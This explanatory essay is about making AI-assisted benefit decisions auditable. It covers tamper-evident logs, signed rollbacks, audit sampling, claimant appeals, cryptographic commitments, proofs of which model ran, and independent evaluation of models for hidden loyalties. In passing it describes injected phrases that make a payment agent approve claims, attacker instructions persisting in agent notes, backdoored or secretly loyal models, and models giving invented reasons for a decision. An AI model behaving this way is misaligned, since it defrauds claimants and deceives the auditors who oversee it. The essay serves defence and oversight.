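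The administrator could also change the 159 to 302, and the shortened log would then look consistent. The agency therefore sends the latest check value to an outside audit office every hour. Once the office holds 159, she cannot rewrite anything up to entry 3 without being caught. She can still remove entries made since the last transmission, and auditors cannot use the log to find actions that were never recorded.

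### Going back to version 7

Nine days after version 8 goes live, caseworkers notice that it never sends them claims from one street. The agency wants version 7 back, but its servers reject old versions to prevent the substitution Kliukovkin describes. Numbered release orders, each signed by two officials, solve this problem. Order 14 was for version 7 and order 15 was for version 8. The servers accept an order only if its number is higher than the last one's, so an attacker cannot reuse order 14, but the officials can issue order 16 for version 7.

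*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that a restored system may still contain the attacker's instructions, for instance in an agent's saved notes. Recovery can also fail altogether if the same credentials give access to both the live system and the backups. The agency should keep the backups under separate credentials, regularly restore one to a spare machine, and compare its scores on old claims with the recorded ones. Restoring version 7 does not correct the roughly 18,000 decisions made under version 8. The log identifies them, so the agency can score those claims again and have caseworkers examine those where the two versions give different results.

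### If someone can forge signatures

Most of these safeguards rely on digital signatures that nobody can forge. In RSA, a widely used method, the public key contains a large number, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can sign as the owner. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and five colleagues factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number from a public challenge, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core.

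Factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, by the standard estimate for the best published method. That is roughly six months on a million cores, which a government or a large cloud company could afford. The usual minimum for new keys is 2048 bits, and factoring a number of that size takes hundreds of billions of times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. The agency should therefore replace any 1024-bit key immediately, including those in old equipment, but faster processors alone are unlikely to endanger its 2048-bit keys.

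A flaw in a signature method would be more serious, because it could remove most of that work at once. AI systems capable of original mathematics could make it more likely that someone finds such a flaw, and whoever finds it might keep it secret. The agency therefore cannot be certain that its method is sound.

It can still prepare by listing where it uses each method and practising a change of keys. It can also sign every release with two methods based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. *AI Data Security* already recommends signatures that resist quantum computers. These may still have other flaws, and some are fairly new, so they are safer alongside an established method than alone.

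Forgery would also cast doubt on old records, because somebody could produce a backdated approval for version 8. The check values at the audit office would help. They depend on the hash function and the auditor's own copy, so a forged signature alone would not be enough to alter the history.

### Urgent repairs

Strict change control can prolong an attack. Suppose the agency learns that a phrase in a letter makes the payment agent approve claims it should refuse. If the repair needs three days of approvals, the system will decide another 6,000 claims before the fault is fixed. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported from surveys of software teams that approval by an outside manager or board was associated with slower recovery from failures but not with fewer failed changes. They recommended review by colleagues, backed by automated tests.

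This is a stronger objection to committee approval than to a second signature, which an on-call colleague can give within minutes. The agency can also stop payments or return to an earlier version before anyone has written a repair, because it has approved and rehearsed both steps in advance. For the repair, it can allow a shorter set of tests, apply the change to 100 claims first, and have it expire after three days unless officials complete the full review. Applying the repair to all claims at once would be risky even in an emergency, as the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 showed.

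Emergency changes should still require two people and leave the same log entries as other changes, because an insider will be tempted to call his own change urgent. Someone outside the team should review every emergency change on the next working day.

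## Checking decisions without trusting the software

Suppose all the benefits agency's controls fail, and version 8 underpays a claimant by €70 a month while every signature verifies. An official could still find the error using the claimant's payslip, her tenancy agreement and a calculator, without knowing whether a hacker, a dishonest supplier or an honest mistake had caused it. Researchers have developed this method most fully for elections, where nobody can prove that a voting machine's software is correct.

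### Paper ballots

In *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) call a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the result. If such a fault does make the result wrong, the error must leave evidence that someone can find.

In *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, Rivest (2008) uses a thought experiment to test whether a voting system depends on its software. An adversary may secretly replace any of the voting software with her own. On a touch-screen machine that keeps only electronic records, she can show the voter one name and store another. A recount would add up the same false records, so the system depends on its software.

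When voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them, someone who tampers with the scanner's software can only make it report a false total. Officials who count a random sample of the ballots by hand have a good chance of noticing, because the voters marked the paper themselves. They can then count all the ballots by hand and get the right result without holding the election again. Rivest calls a system strongly software-independent if it allows this correction, and weakly software-independent if it only allows detection. A system meets his definition even if officials skip the hand count, since they could still do one, but he thinks they should always do at least a small one.

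Rivest finds the usual substitutes inadequate. Officials can cast test votes on election day, but an accomplice at the polling station can signal to malicious code when the votes are real, much as a trigger activates a backdoor. Officials can also check that a machine is running the certified software, but, as with the agency's hash checks, that software may itself contain the fault. Rivest advises election officials to "verify the election results, not the voting system".

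### Decisions with and without a right answer

Suppose the agency pays claimants their rent minus 40% of any monthly income above €800. The claimant's rent is €700 and her income is €1,200, so she should get €700 − 0.4 × €400 = €540, but the system paid €470. The agency can correct this by paying the missing €70, so the check is strong in Rivest's sense.

To check the calculation without trusting the software, the official needs the original payslip or a figure from the employer. Whoever corrupted the calculation may also have altered the copy in the agency's database, so that copy has the same weakness as an electronic vote record. Rivest raises a similar problem with electronic lists of who has voted. If officials make no paper record at the time, they cannot later establish whether the number of ballots is right.

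A risk score cannot be checked this way. Suppose the scoring model gives a claim 0.35, and a caseworker later finds an error in the claim. The score was not necessarily wrong, since about 35 of every 100 claims with that score should contain an error. An auditor can only compare averages across many claims. If caseworkers examined 1,000 claims that scored about 0.35 and found errors in 500, the model would be performing badly, but the auditor would not know whether the cause was tampering or a rise in rents. If someone had lowered the scores of 20 friends' claims, the average would hardly change.

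| Decision | What an independent checker needs | What the check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of a benefit | Original documents and the rule | The error and the right amount |
| Payment of an invoice | Contract, invoice and delivery note | The error, though the money may be gone |
| Reading of an ambiguous tenancy agreement | A second official who has not seen the first decision | Little in a single case, since honest officials may disagree |
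| Risk score | Outcomes of many claims with similar scores | Whether scores are right on average |
| Random choice of a judge | A draw designed to be checked | Nothing, if the draw left no evidence |
| Military target | Fresh evidence about the site | A wrong record, but only usefully before the strike |

The agency can rely less on the score by using it only to decide which claims a caseworker examines first. The final decision then follows from documents and a rule, so an auditor can recalculate it. The auditor also has to recalculate the decisions on some low-scoring claims, in case the model is corrupted.

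### How many decisions to recheck

The agency makes about 60,000 decisions a month, and an auditor recalculates 300 of them, chosen at random. If somebody has altered a share p of all decisions, the probability that she finds at least one is 1 − (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is about 95% if 1% of decisions (600) were altered, and about 14% if 0.05% (30) were. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 30, she would have to recalculate about 6,000 decisions. At half an hour each, that is 3,000 hours of work a month.

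These figures assume that she recognises every altered decision she checks. If she recognises only 70% of them, the 95% falls to 88%. A month without findings also does not rule out substantial fraud. Even if all 300 decisions she checks are correct, almost 600 of the others could have been altered.

The auditor has to draw her sample after the decisions are final, using random numbers that nobody at the agency can predict. An administrator who knew which claims she would recheck could tamper with only the others.

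She can improve her chances by sampling more heavily where fraud is likely. Suppose all 30 altered decisions are among the 1,500 claims whose bank account changed that month. Then 2% of that group are altered, and 300 rechecks within it have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. But an insider who knows that she concentrates on changed accounts will choose another method, so she also needs a general sample.

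### Complaints, appeals and reasons

A claimant who loses her benefit has a strong reason to check the decision, and she knows her own income and rent. Suppose an insider makes the system refuse 30 valid claims in a month. The random sample of 300 had a 14% chance of finding any of them. If each claimant has an independent 5% chance of appealing and showing that the refusal was wrong, the probability that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If each has a 20% chance, the probability is above 99%.

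Appeals do not catch wrongful approvals, because a landlord who receives money he isn't owed will not complain. Finding those errors requires checking samples of decisions and following up tips from colleagues or rivals. Appeals also miss wrongful refusals when claimants are too ill, frightened or busy to challenge them, and an attacker could target these people for that reason.

A claimant can only find an error if she knows what the agency relied on. She learns little from "Refused, income too high". If the letter reads "Refused, monthly income €2,100", a claimant who earns €1,200 can see that two digits were swapped. The letter should therefore give the figures used, their sources, the rule and the calculation. She can then check it much as a voter checks a printed ballot. Rivest's argument requires only that enough voters look at their ballots, and the agency likewise needs only some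 claimants to read their letters carefully.

The program should take these reasons from the records and the rule. If the agency asked its language model to explain a refusal afterwards, the model could produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. A model with a secret loyalty might do so systematically.

One successful appeal looks like an isolated mistake, and the Post Office dismissed complaints about its Horizon accounting software for years. An appeals office should therefore recalculate each decision from the original documents, count errors by landlord, street and software version, and report unusual patterns to someone outside the agency.

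### Committing to a rule in advance

Random draws and secret rules are harder to check. A tax authority, for example, may not want to publish the signs of evasion it looks for. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a method for such cases in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). The authority makes a cryptographic commitment by publishing a short string calculated from its rule and a random key. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the authority cannot later produce a different rule that matches it.

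1. The authority publishes a commitment to its rule before it knows whose cases it will decide.
2. For each case, it commits to the data it used and to the outcome.
3. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives that outcome. Such a proof convinces a reader that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.
4. If a dispute arises, a court can order the authority to open the envelope and can verify that the rule inside is the one it committed to.

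A taxpayer thus learns that the authority applied the same rule to her as to everyone else and did not write it with her in mind, but she doesn't learn whether the rule is lawful or sensible. The authority could also refuse to open the envelope, so somebody needs the power to make it do so.

Kroll and colleagues applied the method to the US Diversity Visa lottery, which randomly selects people who may apply for about 50,000 immigrant visas a year. In May 2011 the State Department announced the winners and then cancelled the result. Because of a programming error, about 90% of them had come from the first two days of a 30-day entry period. About 22,000 people had already learned they had won when the department cancelled the result, and it later held a new draw.

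That error was large enough to show up in the dates, but if an official had replaced ten winners with friends, the list would have looked normal. Kroll pointed out on an LSE blog that if nobody can recreate the state of a system, a reviewer could not confirm the right winner even if all the code were published. An official could also run a fair program repeatedly until it produced a result he liked.

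A draw that outsiders can check needs random numbers that nobody controls. The courts in Sofia or Warsaw could use a simple version to assign cases to judges. Suppose a court has ten judges, numbered 0 to 9. At nine o'clock it numbers the day's cases and publishes a commitment to a secret number, say 4,718. At noon an outside body draws another number in public, say 2,960. For case 31 the sum is 4,718 + 2,960 + 31 = 7,709. The last digit is 9, so the case goes to judge 9. In the evening the court reveals 4,718, and the parties repeat the sum.

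The court could not steer the case to a particular judge, because it fixed its number before the public draw. Neither could the outside body, because it did not know the court's number. A real system would replace the sum with a cryptographic hash, so that nobody could infer one case's judge from another's. It would also need a penalty for a court that falsely claims to have lost its secret number to avoid an unwanted result.

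This method would have prevented someone from swapping ten winners in the visa lottery, but not necessarily the actual 2011 error. If the department had committed to the faulty program, the proofs would have confirmed only that the department ran that program correctly. Somebody would still have had to read or test the program to find the error. A lottery's rule need not be secret, so the department could have published it and let outsiders check it.

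### Proving which model ran

Zero-knowledge proofs were long too slow for language models, but they have improved quickly. Checking a proof can take less computation than repeating the original work, as an example with matrices (tables of numbers) shows. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns, gives C. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications of single numbers, but a checker can pick a random list r of 1,000 numbers and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes three million. If she works with remainders after division by a prime of about two billion, a false C passes with a probability of at most one in two billion. Language models consist largely of matrix multiplications. Modern proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind, and the checker needs only a commitment to the model's weights.

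Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a system that proves every token of a reply from a 32-billion-parameter model.

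Other papers from 2026 show how recent this research is. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proofs for versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) timed zkLLM, an earlier proof system, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes proving only random samples of the computation.

| System and source | Model | Proving time | Conditions |
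|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion parameters | 526 seconds | 16 tokens, 32 processor threads |
| zkLLM, timed by Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2, 7 billion | 388 seconds | One complete inference |
| FlashProve-Next, from Song | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds | Random samples, one GPU |
| Sable, from Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | 4,096 tokens, one GPU |
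| FlashProve, reported by Pogorelec | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds per request on average | 1,024 tokens per request, in batches, one GPU |

The rows measure different things. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Each Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. For FlashProve, Pogorelec gives an overhead of 72 to 94 times per GPU.

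The benefits agency could afford this. Solberg estimates a cost of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. At one such request per claim, 2,000 claims a day would cost $128 and take about 51 hours of GPU time, so three GPUs would be enough. An agent usually makes several requests per claim, which would multiply the cost.

Song mainly objects that FlashProve and its predecessors produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, whereas providers run models with rounded decimals. Solberg proposes running the whole-number version for real users too. In one test, the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original's only 86% of the time, although two other models lost less than two percentage points on standard exams when converted to whole numbers. The agency would therefore have to test and approve the whole-number version as a separate model.

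Song's alternative works with the model as providers run it, but at its default setting it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation or of the generated tokens. This is enough to catch a provider who secretly uses a cheaper model, but it is poor protection against a fraudster, who may only need to change "refuse" to "approve". Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the system's guarantee. Anchuri and colleagues also accept a weaker guarantee in return for speed. Their method checks the values along one path through the network in about 12 milliseconds, and they recommend it for audits that repeat many queries.

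Even the strictest of these proofs shows only that the committed model produced the answer. Like a signature, it remains valid even if the supplier had already trained a backdoor into the model. It still protects the agency against a provider who swaps the model later or an intruder who alters its replies. The checking program may also contain errors, but anyone can write another. FlashProve comes with two checking programs, which agreed on every test proof.

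Proving how a developer trained a model might eventually help more. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs of training that take 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge, on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. A billion tokens contain about two million stretches of that length, and proving them all at 130 seconds each would take about eight years. Developers train on far more than a billion tokens. Even a complete proof would not show whether the data was poisoned.

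### Who should do the checking

An agency that rechecks its own decisions may prefer not to find problems. The conflict of interest is greater if the people testing a model work for the person it secretly favours. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* makes this argument about the United States, where the bodies that evaluate leading models for the government, such as the Commerce Department's testing centre and the National Security Agency, all belong to the executive branch. They have strong reasons to check whether a model favours its developer or a foreign power, but much less reason to check whether it favours the president or their own superiors.

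The executive also has power over the developers. It awards contracts, licenses chip exports, brings antitrust cases and decides which products meet its security standards. A developer could therefore shape a model to please officials even if nobody asks it to. Evaluation adds to the pressure, because officials who judge a model's behaviour can also signal what behaviour they want.

The foundation gives no example of a model loyal to an administration. Its main precedent is the Biden White House's pressure on social media companies to remove posts. Two courts considered that pressure probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them on standing. Judge Lin's finding that the Defense Department had punished Anthropic for protected speech is better evidence of the executive's leverage over AI developers, though that dispute concerned openly stated contract terms. But the argument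 does not depend on a proven case, since nobody would expect the present evaluators to publish one.

The foundation proposes that Congress give the Government Accountability Office, or a new body outside the president's control, the legal power to test models used in government and report the results. Until then, it wants independent researchers to test the commercial versions. It thinks developers may welcome testing, because they could tell an official who asked for a backdoor that auditors would find it. That is too optimistic, because auditors have often missed planted behaviour, especially when they could only query a model. The law would therefore have to give the evaluator access to weights and training data.

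Armies and intelligence services will object to another body examining classified systems, and developers will worry that every additional copy of their weights may leak. But GAO has already examined the Treasury's payment systems and published its findings, so a legislature's auditors can handle sensitive material. Cryptography can help with part of the problem. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system in which judges, police and companies publish cryptographic commitments to secret surveillance orders and prove that they acted consistently, without revealing the targets. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* extends the idea to cases where the rules are secret too, with records that nobody can backdate. Officials can use these designs to prove that they followed a procedure, but not that a model has no hidden loyalty.

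A new evaluator would also struggle to hire experts, since developers can pay far more. Executive agencies currently have much the same problem. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that CISA, one of three agencies responsible for the new voluntary testing of leading models, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. Congress would have to pay for expertise whether it created a new evaluator or relied on existing agencies.

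Political capture is the hardest objection to answer. The Brennan Center describes how the White House adviser David Sacks, after leaving his post, reportedly helped delay the order that set up this testing until the president cut the review period from 90 days to 30. It concludes that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority. But the president's party may control Congress and deny the evaluator funding, or his opponents may use the evaluator to embarrass him. A long fixed term for the evaluator's head, published methods and a right for the minority party to request tests would reduce these risks but not remove them.

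Decisions are easier to check when an auditor can recalculate them. An auditor can check 300 housing claims without access to model weights or expertise in machine learning, and a second auditor chosen by the opposition should arrive at the same amounts. Two evaluators who examine the same language model for a hidden loyalty may disagree in good faith, so their independence matters much more.
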